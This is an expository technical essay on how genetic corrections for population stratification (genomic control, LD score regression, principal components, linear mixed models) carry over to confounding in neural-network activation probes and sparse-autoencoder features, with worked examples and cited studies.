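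Even a small violation could matter when the conclusion rests on the slope. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* re-examines an earlier claim that natural selection had made people in Britain taller. Part of the evidence was that the association between height and a measure of recent selection grew stronger with the LD score, which would point to real effects only if stratification left the slope alone. (Comparisons between siblings offer a check that does not need this assumption.)

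The regression can also give wrong results without any selection. Bulik-Sullivan and colleagues calculated LD scores from a reference sample of 378 Europeans, and average scores were 7% higher among Finns and 8% lower among Tuscans. If the reference scores are too high for the population under study, the intercept is too low, and vice versa. If only rare variants cause a trait, the slope can be negative and the intercept can exceed the mean chi-squared.

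### Applying both methods to activations

Genomic control is a poor fit for raw activation coordinates. A concept can be spread over many coordinates, as the causes of height are spread over the genome, and probing datasets are large enough to detect very weak associations. With 8,000 texts, a correlation of 0.03 gives a chi-squared of about 7. If half of the coordinates had a correlation of at least that size with the concept, λ would be about 16, whether the correlations came from the concept or from the source of the texts.

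Learned features are more promising, because most of the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder are probably unrelated to any given concept. But a confounder may affect a few hundred features strongly rather than all of them slightly. Suppose 5% of 16,384 features respond to a text's format, which gives each of them a very large chi-squared, and the rest are unrelated to the label. The median chi-squared rises only slightly, so λ is 1.13. Dividing every chi-squared by 1.13 would leave roughly 800 false associations.

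Researchers who scan learned features do correct for the number of tests. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested features in several models, including GPT-2 and Gemma 2, and selected among them with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of chance findings among the selected features. Like the strict threshold in genetics, this procedure does not protect against confounding. The potential for confounding was large. When Guo and colleagues pooled prompts with different tasks, answers and lengths, differences between those groups typically accounted for most of a probe's weight on a feature, so they analysed each group separately.

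LD score regression has a more basic problem. A feature's score is easy to compute as the sum of its squared correlations with the other features, but features that respond to the same source would have high scores because the source makes them correlate with one another.

In the earlier example, the twenty source-related features are all more common in forum posts, so any two have a correlation of 0.36, which is 0.13 when squared. Each feature's score is therefore 1 + 19 × 0.13, or about 3.5. Features unrelated to the source or to one another have a score of 1. The confounded features have a chi-squared of about 120 and the others average 1, so a line through the two groups has a slope of 48 and an intercept of −47. The regression would attribute all of the inflation to real effects, even though confounding caused all of it.

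Population structure causes the same kind of correlation in genomes. *Application of Association Mapping to Understanding the Genetic Diversity* (Abdurakhmonov and Abdukarimov, 2008) describes how mixing populations with different allele frequencies produces correlations even between variants on different chromosomes. Geneticists avoid most of these correlations by counting only nearby variants. Bulik-Sullivan and colleagues counted variants within one centimorgan, a distance at which two variants are separated about 1% of the time when DNA passes from parent to child. Doubling the distance changed the average score by less than 1%, so population structure contributed very little to it.

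Activations aren't arranged along a chromosome, so a feature has no obvious set of neighbours to include in its score. A researcher could calculate the correlations within a single source to keep differences between sources out of the scores. But this requires source labels, and a researcher who has them can compare false and true claims within each source without the regression. To use the regression with an unknown confounder, researchers would need a reason, like drift in genetics, to expect the confounder to affect features regardless of how they correlate, and there is no such reason for source, language or format.

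### Random labels and permutation tests

Probing researchers have their own checks for results that would appear even without a real association. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) traces one of them, the *control task*, to Hewitt and Liang (2019). The researcher replaces the real labels with random ones and retrains the probe. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. High accuracy on random labels shows that the probe can learn arbitrary answers, or that information leaked from the training data into the test data.

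A control task can't detect confounding, because its random labels are unrelated to both the property being probed and the confounder. In the two-source example, the probe that only recognises forum posts is right 70% of the time. If 40% of the random labels are "false claim", a probe trained on them does best on new texts by always answering "no false claim", which is right 60% of the time. The forum-post probe therefore has a selectivity of 10 percentage points, all of it due to the source.

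A *permutation test* turns the comparison into a p-value. The researcher shuffles the labels many times, refits the probe each time, and counts how often a shuffled result matches or exceeds the real one. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one. In the two-source example, probably none of 999 shuffles would come close to 70%, so the p-value would be 0.001, which correctly rules out chance as the explanation.

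A better test shuffles the labels only within each source. It randomly reassigns the 600 false-claim labels among the forum posts and the 200 among the newspaper articles. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use the source to score 70%, so the original 70% is no longer unusual. This test needs a source label for each text and at least one source that has texts both with and without false claims.

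### Braun's test of a corrected probe

Braun tried to build a probe that detects benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, after subtracting what can be predicted from the questions' text alone. The probe compares suspect questions with reference questions believed to be absent from the training data.

The method requires the two sets of questions to be exchangeable. If there were no contamination, someone who saw only the text of a question should do no better than chance at telling which set it came from. Randomly choosing which questions go into the training data guarantees this. The requirement is approximately met by new questions written to match the old ones, such as GSM1k, which imitates the maths benchmark GSM8K, or by a held-out part of the same training corpus. Sets separated by date or drawn from different websites don't meet it, and most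 benchmarks have no reference set that does.

Braun also reads the activations before the model receives the answer. A probe that used activations from after that point might detect that the question is easy for the model, which is the outcome that contamination is supposed to explain.

The obvious statistic, the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the text, can produce far too many false positives. Braun tried it on simulated activations with no contamination, where a test at the 5% level should give a positive result 5% of the time. It did so 3% of the time when the text classifier had 96 input variables and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. With more variables, the text classifier estimated its weights less accurately and scored lower, which increased the difference.

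Braun therefore compared the probe's accuracy across layers, using weights that sum to zero. The text classifier has the same score at every layer, so its score cancels out. But this comparison assumes that superficial differences between the two sets are equally easy to read at every layer. When Braun made these differences easier to read in later layers, the false positive rate reached 72%. In a second simulator, where noise built up from layer to layer, the differences became harder to read in later layers, and the test lost all its power.

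Braun corrected the main comparison by subtracting the result of a *placebo* comparison. For the placebo, Braun split the reference questions into two halves that differ in a surface property of the text. The model has seen neither half, so any difference in how well a probe separates them across layers must come from the text. Braun chose a split whose halves were about as easy to separate at the embedding layer, before the model has processed the text, as the suspect and reference questions were.

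The remaining two choices are how to estimate chance variation and how many questions to use in the placebo. The table shows false positive rates for each rejected choice and its replacement. The second and fourth rows are from the first simulator only.

| Rejected choice | False positives | Replacement | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy minus text-only accuracy | 3% to 99% | Comparison across layers | 0% to 2.5% |
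| Assume text differences are equally readable at every layer | 2% to 72% | Subtract a placebo result | 5% to 8% |
| Resample questions but keep the fitted probe | 3% to 9% | Shuffle labels and refit | 2% to 2.5% |
| Placebo with half as many questions | 22% | Placebo of equal size | 7% |

Braun ran only 40 to 60 simulated studies per setting, so noise could explain part of the smaller gaps, especially in the third row. The failures at 99% and 72% are far too large to be noise.

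In its first tests on real models, the method behaved as intended. Braun ran it on two small Pythia models, using the date-split dataset WikiMIA and samples from the models' training corpus, the Pile. The text-only classifier scored about 0.86 on WikiMIA, so Braun's procedure gave no verdict. It scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on the Pile samples, and none of the four Pile tests found contamination. The placebo result varied across layers by 13 to 29 percentage points on WikiMIA and by 3 to 4 on the Pile. The correction was therefore large where the texts differed and small where they did not, but this is a limited check because it rests on six tests of three pairs of text sets.

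The most informative test used a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers had deliberately added a random part of PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, to its training data. The added questions appeared 7 times in the training data of one version of the model and 50 times in that of another. The rest of the benchmark served as the reference set, and because the split was random, the exchangeability requirement held by design. Braun gave the probe either the full 44-word record or only the 7-word question.

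| Times seen | Text given | Corrected statistic | p-value, placebo treated as exact | Placebo variation relative to the null | p-value, placebo variation included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | +0.0035 | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | +0.0049 | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | +0.0108 | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | −0.0046 | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |

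One of the four tests was significant at first (p = 0.0075), but it was for the model that had seen the questions 7 times, and 50 exposures should leave a stronger trace. With the same model and questions, the shorter text gave a statistic of the opposite sign. The comparison across layers was not significant until Braun subtracted the placebo result, so the apparent finding came entirely from that correction.

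Braun then repeated the placebo split with eight random seeds for each test. Across seeds, the standard deviation of the correction was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation null, the distribution of results from shuffled labels. The permutation test had ignored this variation by treating the correction as a fixed number. When Braun added random noise of the measured size to the shuffled results, the p-value of 0.0075 rose to 0.0745, and none of the four tests was significant.

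The simulations had missed the problem because Braun could split their reference set on a close stand-in for the property that made the texts differ. With real text, a researcher has to guess that property, and a poor guess makes the split almost arbitrary. The new p-values are also approximate, because they rely on errors in the placebo result being independent of the main comparison, although both use some of the same reference questions.

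The negative results don't rule out a weak trace of the questions in the model, which the test could easily have missed. In simulations, the test needed an accuracy difference of about one to two percentage points between the embedding layer and the best layer to detect a trace 80% of the time.

Genomic control rarely has this problem, because λ is a median over hundreds of thousands of variants or more, so its sampling error is usually small. Braun's correction depended on one split of a limited set of questions. Researchers who estimate a correction from so little data need to repeat the estimate and include its variation in the p-value.

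## How does adjusting for principal components work, and what would it remove from activations?

Genomic control and LD score regression measure how much confounding a study contains, but neither can distinguish false associations from real ones. That requires an estimate of each person's ancestry, which researchers can get from the genotypes because people with shared ancestry resemble each other slightly at a great many variants. EIGENSTRAT, which Alkes Price and colleagues introduced in 2006, extracts this estimate without ancestry labels and subtracts its influence from every test. Ma and Amos (2010), in *Theoretical Formulation of Principal Components Analysis*, called it the "gold standard" for correcting stratification.

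### The EIGENSTRAT procedure

1. **Standardise the genotypes.** If f is the frequency of the counted allele, the average genotype is 2f. The researcher subtracts 2f from each person's genotype and divides by √(2f(1 − f)), the standard deviation expected under random mating (Privé, Luu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient toolkit implementing best practices for principal component analysis*, give the formula). Rare and common variants then carry equal weight.
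2. **Find the leading components.** The researcher computes the covariance between every pair of people across all variants. The top eigenvectors of this table are the principal components, as *Genome-Wide Association Studies for Methane Production in Dairy Cattle* sets out. Each component gives every person a score. It also gives every variant a *loading*, the weight of that variant in the score.
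3. **Residualise the variant and the trait.** The researcher regresses each variant on the chosen components and subtracts the prediction, then does the same to the trait. *ETHNOPRED* describes this as adjusting both by the amounts attributable to ancestry.
4. **Test what remains.** The squared correlation between the two residuals, multiplied by roughly the number of people, gives a chi-squared statistic.

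In the example of two groups of 1,000 people, the variant and the trait had a false association with a chi-squared of 120. Suppose the first component recovers group membership exactly, so that everyone in group A has one score and everyone in group B another. Ma and Amos prove that removing such a component is the same as subtracting each group's average. In group A, 80% carry the variant and 60% have the trait, which gives these residuals:

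| Group A | People | Variant residual | Trait residual | Product, summed over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers with the trait | 480 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +38.4 |
| Carriers without it | 320 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −38.4 |
| Non-carriers with the trait | 120 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −38.4 |
| Non-carriers without it | 80 | −0.8 | −0.6 | +38.4 |

The products add up to zero. In group B they are plus and minus 25.6 and also cancel, so chi-squared falls from 120 to 0.

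The correction depends on how closely the component scores track group membership. If their correlation were 0.9 instead of 1, the false association would still have a chi-squared of about 7. That is below the genome-wide significance threshold of about 30, but with ten times as many people and the same correlation, the chi-squared would be about 70.

### Why the leading components usually reflect ancestry

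A component has a large variance when many variants shift together, and ancestry shifts nearly all of them. In the earlier case, carrier rates differed between the two groups by random amounts, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A typical variant then has a squared correlation of only 0.0025 with group membership, too little to identify anyone's group. But a component that separates the groups combines this small signal across the whole genome. If the average component has a variance of 1, this one has a variance of about 1 + 2,000 × 0.0025 = 6, where 2,000 is the number of people. With 100,000 independent variants, chance alone would rarely produce a variance above about 1.3.

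This variance grows in proportion to the number of people. Ma and Amos also show that separating several populations takes one component fewer than the number of populations, and that the closest populations separate last. When they analysed four groups (Chinese people in Denver, Japanese people in Tokyo, Gujarati Indians in Houston and Tuscans), the Chinese and Japanese samples separated only on the third component.

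The first principal component can correlate very strongly with ancestry. Grinde, Browning and colleagues (2024), in *Adjusting for principal components can induce collider bias in genome-wide association studies*, studied three samples of African Americans, whose proportions of African and European ancestry vary widely. The first component had a correlation of 0.993 to 0.998 with the estimated African proportion, while later components had correlations close to zero.

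### Components that reflect one stretch of DNA

Variants can also shift together because they are close together on a chromosome. The best-known case is an *inversion*, a stretch of chromosome that runs in the opposite direction in some people. The two orientations rarely exchange DNA, so people inherit the variants within the stretch as a block. *Analysis and Application of European Genetic Substructure Using 300 K SNP Information* found that the second component among northern Europeans split them into three clusters. All the variants that best distinguished the outer clusters lay within 3.8 million letters of DNA on chromosome 8, in a region with a known inversion. The three clusters correspond to people with zero, one or two inverted copies. *Investigation of Inversion Polymorphisms in the Human Genome Using Principal Components Analysis* describes the middle cluster as a mixture of the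 other two, which explains why the clusters are equally spaced.

Adjusting for this component lowered the inflation factor λ from 1.073 to 1.048, even though it described one region instead of ancestry. A falling λ is therefore weak evidence that a component was worth including.

A better check is to plot a component's loadings in order along the genome. If the component reflects ancestry, the plot is flat because variants across the genome each contribute a little. If it reflects an inversion or another block of linked variants, the plot has a tall peak in one place. UK Biobank supplies 40 components with its data on about half a million people. Privé and colleagues found clear peaks in components 19 to 40, so they recommend using only the first 16 to 18.

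Privé and colleagues also automated the check. Their program combines each variant's loadings into one score, smooths the scores along the genome, removes any stretch that stands out, and recomputes the components, repeating until nothing stands out. On UK Biobank, it still found new stretches after five rounds.

Adjusting for unnecessary components can create false associations as well as hide real ones. In the African American samples, components after the first often had peaks on several chromosomes. Grinde and colleagues simulated a trait that depended on a single variant on chromosome 4. Adjusting for one component gave the right answer, but adjusting for four also produced a false association on chromosome 6.

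To see why, suppose a component is the sum of a variant on chromosome 4 and an unrelated variant on chromosome 6. Among people with the same total, those with more copies of the chromosome 6 variant have fewer copies of the chromosome 4 variant. If the chromosome 4 variant raises the trait, then after adjusting for the component, the chromosome 6 variant will seem to lower it by the same amount. This is *collider bias*, in which adjusting for a variable that depends on two others creates an association between them.

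Geneticists try to prevent the problem by *pruning*, which means discarding variants that correlate strongly with their neighbours before computing the components. In one of the three samples, pruning from 551,025 variants to 49,723 flattened the loadings. In another, the peaks remained even after stricter pruning. Excluding regions on a published list of troublesome ones only moved the peaks elsewhere. Grinde and colleagues looked at twelve recent articles in a leading genetics journal that had adjusted for components, and only one mentioned either step.

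### How many components, and how well the method works

There is no agreed rule for how many components to adjust for, but studies often use between one and ten. In *Tracing Sub-Structure in the European American Population with PCA-Informative Markers*, Paschou, Drineas and colleagues (2008) compared each component with what a random matrix of the same kind would produce. In two samples of European Americans, the first component contained far more structure than a random one, and the rest contained less than 20% more, so the researchers kept only the first.

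Paschou and colleagues then simulated studies of 1,000 people of mixed ancestry and counted the variants with p-values below 0.0001. Without correction, the test flagged 61.8% of strongly stratified variants that had no effect. Correcting with an ancestry estimate from 400 well-chosen variants reduced this to 0.01%, the rate expected by chance. It also reduced the share of real effects detected from 51.1% to 41.4%.

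Ma and Amos compared EIGENSTRAT with two methods that use the true population labels. The table shows the share of variants each method reported as significant in simulations with three populations. In these simulations, the harmful allele was rarer in the populations that supplied more of the sample.

| Populations | Variants | No correction | EIGENSTRAT | Subtract population averages | Labels as covariates |
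|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As different as distant European groups | No effect | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| | Real effect | 0.0% | 41.1% | 42.2% | 46.9% |
| More closely related | No effect | 99.5% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| | Real effect | 0.0% | 21.8% | 41.8% | 46.7% |

The zeros come from stratification strong enough to reverse the real effects, so the uncorrected test found highly significant associations but marked the wrong allele as harmful. With the more distant populations, EIGENSTRAT did almost as well as the methods that had the labels. With closer populations, it produced more than twice as many false positives as subtracting the true averages and found about half as many real effects. Closely related groups produce weaker components, so chance variation between individuals makes the scores less accurate. For probes, a subtle confounder would be hard to recover for the same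 reason.

Adding components is only a partial remedy. Bouaziz, Ambroise and Guedj (2011), in *Accounting for Population Stratification in Practice*, simulated a sample from five populations in Africa, Asia and Europe. EIGENSTRAT with five components exceeded the intended 5% false positive rate. Using more than ten components brought the rate back down but considerably reduced power. Logistic regression with the same five components as covariates kept the rate at 5%, and Bouaziz and colleagues recommend it for every kind of population structure they tried.

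Principal components also miss relationships within families. In one simulation with undeclared relatives, *A Kinship-Based Modification of the Armitage Trend Test* reported that component methods had false positive rates 1.5 to 3 times too high, while a test using a relatedness matrix, as mixed models do, stayed close to the intended rate.

### What the leading components of activations contain

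Adjusting for principal components works in genetics because we have reason to expect the leading components to capture ancestry, but the leading components of a network's activations won't necessarily capture a confounder.

In many language models, the first principal component mostly reflects a few *massive activations*. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these as a handful of coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, concentrated at one token position and nearly the same for every input. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured their effect in ten models, including GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, and found that the first component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. This component mainly separates the few tokens with massive activations from all the others, so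 it contains little information about a text's source or whether the text is true.

How much this matters depends on which tokens and layer a researcher uses. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text cut the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, so a probe that reads only the last token of a long prompt may avoid the problem in that model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7% without the first token. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component held 93% to 94% of the variance at two earlier layers and 11% at the last layer.

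Delisle and Tan also trained sparse autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points, with and without this component, and ranked the learned features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In the seven models where the component was most dominant, 4% to 39.5% of the top 50 features reappeared in another run when the component was kept, compared with 73% to 99.5% when it was removed before training. Removing it changed the performance of probes for sentiment, news topic and emotion, built on the 20 most informative features, by less than one percentage point on average in every model. Removing the first component therefore seems safe for concepts like these. It probably does little to reduce confounding, though Delisle and Tan did not test that.

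Later components can capture a real confounder, such as language. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) collected activations for thousands of sentences and their translations, computed the first 150 components at each layer, and picked the one that best separated the two languages. Pushing activations along this direction switched the output language in all seven models. In Qwen 3.5-2B, for example, a push towards Chinese at layer 18 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a push of the same size in a random direction.

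This is good evidence that a single component can carry language, but EIGENSTRAT would have trouble using it. Srivastav needed language labels to pick the component out of 150, and a researcher who removed the first ten without labels might miss it. Removing the component also left much of the language information intact. In one test, 89% of the output characters were Chinese without intervention. Deleting the component at an early or middle layer barely changed this share, while deleting it at the final layer reduced it to 17.6%. Later layers may have rebuilt the deleted information, or other directions may also carry language.

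The concept a researcher wants to study can also lie along a leading component. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) examined speech models that can listen and talk at the same time. Listening and speaking separated along the first component in the lower layers and along the second in the deeper ones. Removing the first two components as a precaution would have deleted most of this distinction. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) found a more general version of the problem when splitting activations into a part that carries meaning and a part that carries everything else. Methods that chose the split by variance left much more of the meaning in the wrong part than the paper's own method did.

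Inspecting the loadings would help identify components that reflect massive activations, since their weight would fall on a few coordinates, much as the weight of a component that reflects an inversion falls on a few neighbouring variants. It wouldn't help distinguish a component that reflects language from one that reflects truth, because both can be spread over many coordinates, and the coordinates have no natural order in which to look for peaks.

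### When the concept lies on a removed component

The result depends on which property varies most, as two small calculations show. The first uses the two-source example, in which a probe used twenty source-related features to recognise forum posts and reached 70% accuracy. Any two of these features have a correlation of 0.36. After standardisation, their shared component has a variance of 1 + 19 × 0.36 = 7.8, compared with about 1 for a feature unrelated to the others. If texts far outnumber features, this will be the first component. Removing it requires no source labels. As intended, this eliminates the average difference between forum posts and newspaper articles, and a linear probe's accuracy falls back to the 60% baseline.

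For the other calculation, suppose the concept varies more than the source. The half of the texts that have the concept average +2 on the first component, and the other half average −2, with a standard deviation of 1 within each half. A probe that checks whether this score is positive is right 97.7% of the time. The source of the text, which is unrelated to the concept in this dataset, shifts the second component by +1 or −1, again with a standard deviation of 1. A probe for the source is right 84% of the time. The first component has a variance of 5 and the second has a variance of 2.

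Removing the first component lowers the concept probe's accuracy to 50%, which is chance, but leaves the source probe's at 84%, so the correction has removed the concept instead of the nuisance variable. Residualising the label as well doesn't help, because nothing in the remaining activations could predict it.

The loss is smaller when the concept lies only partly on the removed component. If the component holds half of the squared distance between the two averages, a probe on the rest can still reach 92% accuracy, falling to 74% if the component holds 90%. A modest drop in accuracy after removing a component is therefore hard to interpret, because the probe may have lost a confounder or part of the concept.

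### More texts than coordinates

Removing a few components does little damage in a GWAS, partly because of how many people and variants the study includes. A study of 1,000 people has at most 999 components, however many variants it measures, so removing ten of them removes about 1% of the variation in a variant unrelated to ancestry. The variant being tested is also one of hundreds of thousands, so it has almost no influence on the components. Even the strongly stratified variant in the two-group example keeps 64% of its variation after the correction.

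There is much less room to remove components from a probe's activations, because once texts outnumber coordinates, activations have only as many components as coordinates, which is 768 for BERT. Removing all 768 would set every activation to zero (after centring), whether the dataset had 1,000 texts or 180,000. Removing all 999 components in the genetic study would also leave nothing, but the number of components there grows with the sample. Because a probe uses all coordinates together, it can no longer use the direction of a removed component at all.

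Learned features are closer to the genetic case. They can outnumber the texts, so a researcher could remove a few components and then test the features one at a time. A concept that affects many features would still produce its own leading component. Some statisticians shrink large components instead of deleting them, which does less damage if they choose the wrong components.

### Removing components from word embeddings

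Researchers have tried component removal the longest on word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that these vectors reproduced gender stereotypes about occupations, and proposed removing the bias by deleting a gender direction from them. Their method led to corrections based on principal components.

Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, tested this approach on three sets of embeddings: GloVe, Word2Vec and FastText. They subtracted the vector for "she" from the vector for "he", did the same for other gendered pairs, and computed the principal components of the differences. The first component held about 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten more than 93%. They then removed more and more components from every word and measured four things:

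| Measure | What it captures | Result as more components go |
|---|---|---|
| Direct bias | How far gender-neutral words lie along the gender direction | Falls almost to zero after one component, then stays there |
| Associative bias (WEAT) | Whether one set of words is closer than another to a set of attribute words | Changes slowly and unevenly, and differs between embeddings |
| Displacement | How far the average word has moved | Rises steadily |
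| Neighbour stability | Share of a word's nearest neighbours that stay the same | Declines overall |

Kresin and colleagues conclude that direct bias is concentrated in the first component, that associative bias is spread over many dimensions, and that removing more components damages the meaning of the embeddings.

The results for direct bias and displacement follow partly from how the measures are defined. If the gender direction is nearly the same as the first component, deleting that component must bring direct bias close to zero. Displacement must also rise, because each deletion moves the words further from where they started. The other two measures are more informative. Deleting the first component could have removed associative bias, but it did not. The decline in neighbour stability suggests some loss of meaning, although a successful correction should also change some neighbours,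 since words that were close only because of gender should move apart.

The method also had an advantage over EIGENSTRAT. Kresin and colleagues computed their components from pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, so they already knew the first component would represent gender. An unlabelled analysis of the whole vocabulary would not guarantee this. Even with this advantage, deleting one direction left associations with gender that other measures could still detect.

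## What do mixed models add, and which genetic corrections have been tried on neural networks?

Adjusting for principal components, as EIGENSTRAT does, requires choosing how many components to remove, and it does not account for relatedness within families. A *linear mixed model* addresses both problems by using the genetic similarity between every pair of people in the study. Animal breeders used such models for decades before geneticists adapted them to genome-wide scans, first in plants and mice and then in humans.

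### The model and its estimate

The model adds one term to the regression of a trait on a variant (with the average already subtracted):

y = xβ + g + e

Here e is independent noise with variance σ_e², and y, x and β are as before. The new term, g, stands for everything else that genetically similar people have in common, mainly the effects of all their other variants. Those effects are unknown, so the model treats g as a random draw with covariance σ_g²K, where K is the *relatedness matrix*. Two people with a large entry in K can then have similar traits for reasons unrelated to x.

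Sul and colleagues compute each entry of K by multiplying two people's standardised genotypes at each variant and averaging the products over all variants. In their example of ten SNPs in mice, two classical laboratory strains share the same allele at nine. A researcher can therefore expect the SNPs' combined effect on body weight to be similar in both strains, even without knowing which SNPs affect it. A classical and a wild-derived strain share few alleles, so the combined effects will probably differ.

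Together, g and e give the trait a covariance of V = σ_g²K + σ_e²I, where I is the identity matrix. Ordinary regression ignores the first part, so a hundred relatives with the same variant and the same trait count as a hundred independent pieces of evidence. The mixed model uses generalised least squares instead:

β̂ = (xᵀV⁻¹x)⁻¹ xᵀV⁻¹y

This amounts to multiplying both x and y by V^(−1/2), which makes the observations independent again, and then running an ordinary regression.

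The researcher also has to estimate σ_g² and σ_e² by searching for the values that make the observed traits most likely. Each step of the search requires inverting V, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of people. EMMA, a 2008 algorithm, made the search practical by splitting K into its eigenvectors and eigenvalues once, after which each step takes little computation.

### Shrinking components instead of removing them

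The eigenvectors of K are the principal components from the previous section. Along a component with eigenvalue d, the trait has variance σ_g²d + σ_e², and the component's weight in the estimate of β is 1 / (σ_g²d + σ_e²). The table sets σ_g² and σ_e² to 1 and compares these weights with those from removing the first component.

| Eigenvalue | Weight in the mixed model | Weight after removing the first component |
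|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1/51 ≈ 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 | 1 |

Component adjustment either removes a component's influence or leaves it untouched, while the mixed model reduces every component's influence by degree. *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (Nava, Bühlmann and Sigrist, 2026) calls the mixed model a "continuous analogue" of component adjustment. *Correcting for Population Structure and Kinship Using the Linear Mixed Model* (Hoffman, 2013) analyses the same relationship and proposes an intermediate version that uses the data to determine how many components the correction needs.

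Shrinking leaves some confounding behind. In the example of two groups of 1,000 people, the component that separates the groups had an eigenvalue, or variance, of about 6. If g and e each account for half of the trait's variance, shrinking reduces the false association's chi-squared from 120 to about 13, whereas removing the component exactly brought it to 0. With 20,000 people instead of 2,000, the eigenvalue is about 51, and chi-squared falls from 1,200 to about 3. The correction is stronger in larger samples because ancestry stands out more clearly from chance variation.

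This remainder may be one reason researchers often combine the two methods. *Including diverse and admixed populations in genetic epidemiology research* describes adding principal components to a mixed model as common when a study pools people of several ancestries.

Sul and colleagues report λ, the inflation factor, for ten traits in 5,326 people from northern Finland. Three of them are in the table.

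| Trait | No correction | Close relatives removed | 100 components | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.193 | 1.152 | 1.080 | 1.002 |
| LDL cholesterol | 1.093 | 1.089 | 1.040 | 1.002 |
| Body mass index | 1.036 | 1.028 | 1.024 | 1.001 |

They conclude that only the mixed model corrects adequately. But a λ of 1 is not clearly the right target for height, because real effects also raise λ. With a heritability of 0.4, a million variants and a typical LD score of 50, the LD score regression formula implies that real effects alone would add about 0.1 to the average chi-squared in a study of this size. The mixed model may have removed some of that increase as well.

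*Limitations of principal components in quantitative genetic association models for human studies* (2023), however, notes that earlier comparisons of the two methods gave mixed results and unclear guidance, partly because they simulated simple populations and did not vary the number of components.

### When the tested variant is also in the relatedness matrix

A mixed model can remove real effects because researchers usually compute K from all the variants, including the one they are testing. The variant then appears in the model twice, once in x and once in g. *A Fast and Powerful Empirical Bayes Method for Genome-Wide Association Studies* describes these two terms as competing, because g explains part of the variant's effect and leaves less for β. Geneticists call this *proximal contamination*. Leaving only the tested variant out of K would not solve the problem, because its neighbours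 carry much of the same information through linkage disequilibrium.

The usual remedy is to leave the whole chromosome being tested out of the relatedness matrix, K. To test variants on chromosome 7, the researcher computes K from all the other chromosomes. In a study of blood cell traits in 6,407 people, *Complimentary Methods for Multivariate Genome-Wide Association Study Identify New Susceptibility Genes* used 22 relatedness matrices, one for each numbered human chromosome.

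Gonzales, Seo and colleagues (2018), in *Genome wide association analysis in a mouse advanced intercross line*, checked the remedy on a trait with a known cause. They used 1,063 mice descended from two inbred strains through more than fifty generations of crossing. Albinism in these mice comes from one gene on chromosome 7. The researchers scanned for the gene with three models, then repeated each scan without testing variants on chromosome 7. Any inflation in the repeat scans has to come from the mice's relatedness, because the true cause was no longer being tested.

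| Model | All chromosomes tested | Chromosome 7 not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | Strong inflation | Substantial inflation |
| Mixed model, K from all chromosomes | Little inflation | Too few low p-values |
| Mixed model, K without the tested chromosome | Intermediate inflation | No inflation |

The standard mixed model overcorrects, as the second column shows, although it looks best in the first. Leaving out a chromosome produced some inflation in the scan where the true cause was among the tested variants and none in the scan where it was not, as expected. Albinism is an unusually easy case because one gene fully determines the trait, so the example is better evidence of the error's direction than of its usual size.

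The remedy depends on two facts about genomes. Ancestry affects variants on every chromosome, so K still captures it when one chromosome is left out. Apart from ancestry and close family ties, a variant is also nearly uncorrelated with variants on other chromosomes, so leaving out its own chromosome removes the effect under test from K.

### What a mixed model would do to activations

A mixed model doesn't change the fitted weights of the most common kind of linear probe, a least-squares probe fitted to all coordinates at once, if there are more texts than coordinates and K is computed from those same coordinates. The mixed model changes only how much each component counts in the fit. The probe has one free weight per component, so it fits each component as closely as it can regardless of how much that component counts.

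The correction starts to matter when something limits the fit, such as a penalty on large weights. Nava and colleagues show this for gradient boosting, a method that builds a prediction from many small decision trees. Reweighting the components slows learning along the large ones, but a model that trains long enough still fits the confounded pattern. The method works only if training stops after the model has learned the real signal but before it learns much of the confounding.

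A mixed model would also change the results if the researcher tested coordinates or learned features one at a time, as in a GWAS, but it could shrink the concept along with the confounder. Suppose a concept has a correlation of 0.05 with each of 4,096 coordinates in a set of 8,000 texts. Its direction then has an eigenvalue of about 1 + 8,000 × 0.0025 = 21, and with both variances equal to 1, its weight is 1/22, or about 0.05. Nothing in K distinguishes a concept from a source, so a source with the same average correlation would get the same weight.

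Leaving out a chromosome would fix this in genetics, but leaving out the tested coordinate of an activation changes almost nothing, because the other 4,095 also contain the concept. Leaving out half of the coordinates doesn't help either, because K is an average over coordinates, so the concept's eigenvalue is still about 21.

Some other division of the network would have to play the part of chromosomes, with the concept confined to one division and the confounder present in all of them. Three candidates come to mind:

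- **Layers.** Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a concept present at one layer is usually still present at the next.
- **Attention heads.** These components of a layer compute their outputs separately, so one head might carry a concept that others lack. But the outputs of earlier layers feed into all of them.
- **Clusters of correlated learned features.** In the two-source example, the twenty features that respond to forum posts would form a cluster. To test one of them, the researcher would leave the whole cluster out of K, which would also remove the source from K and leave the test uncorrected.

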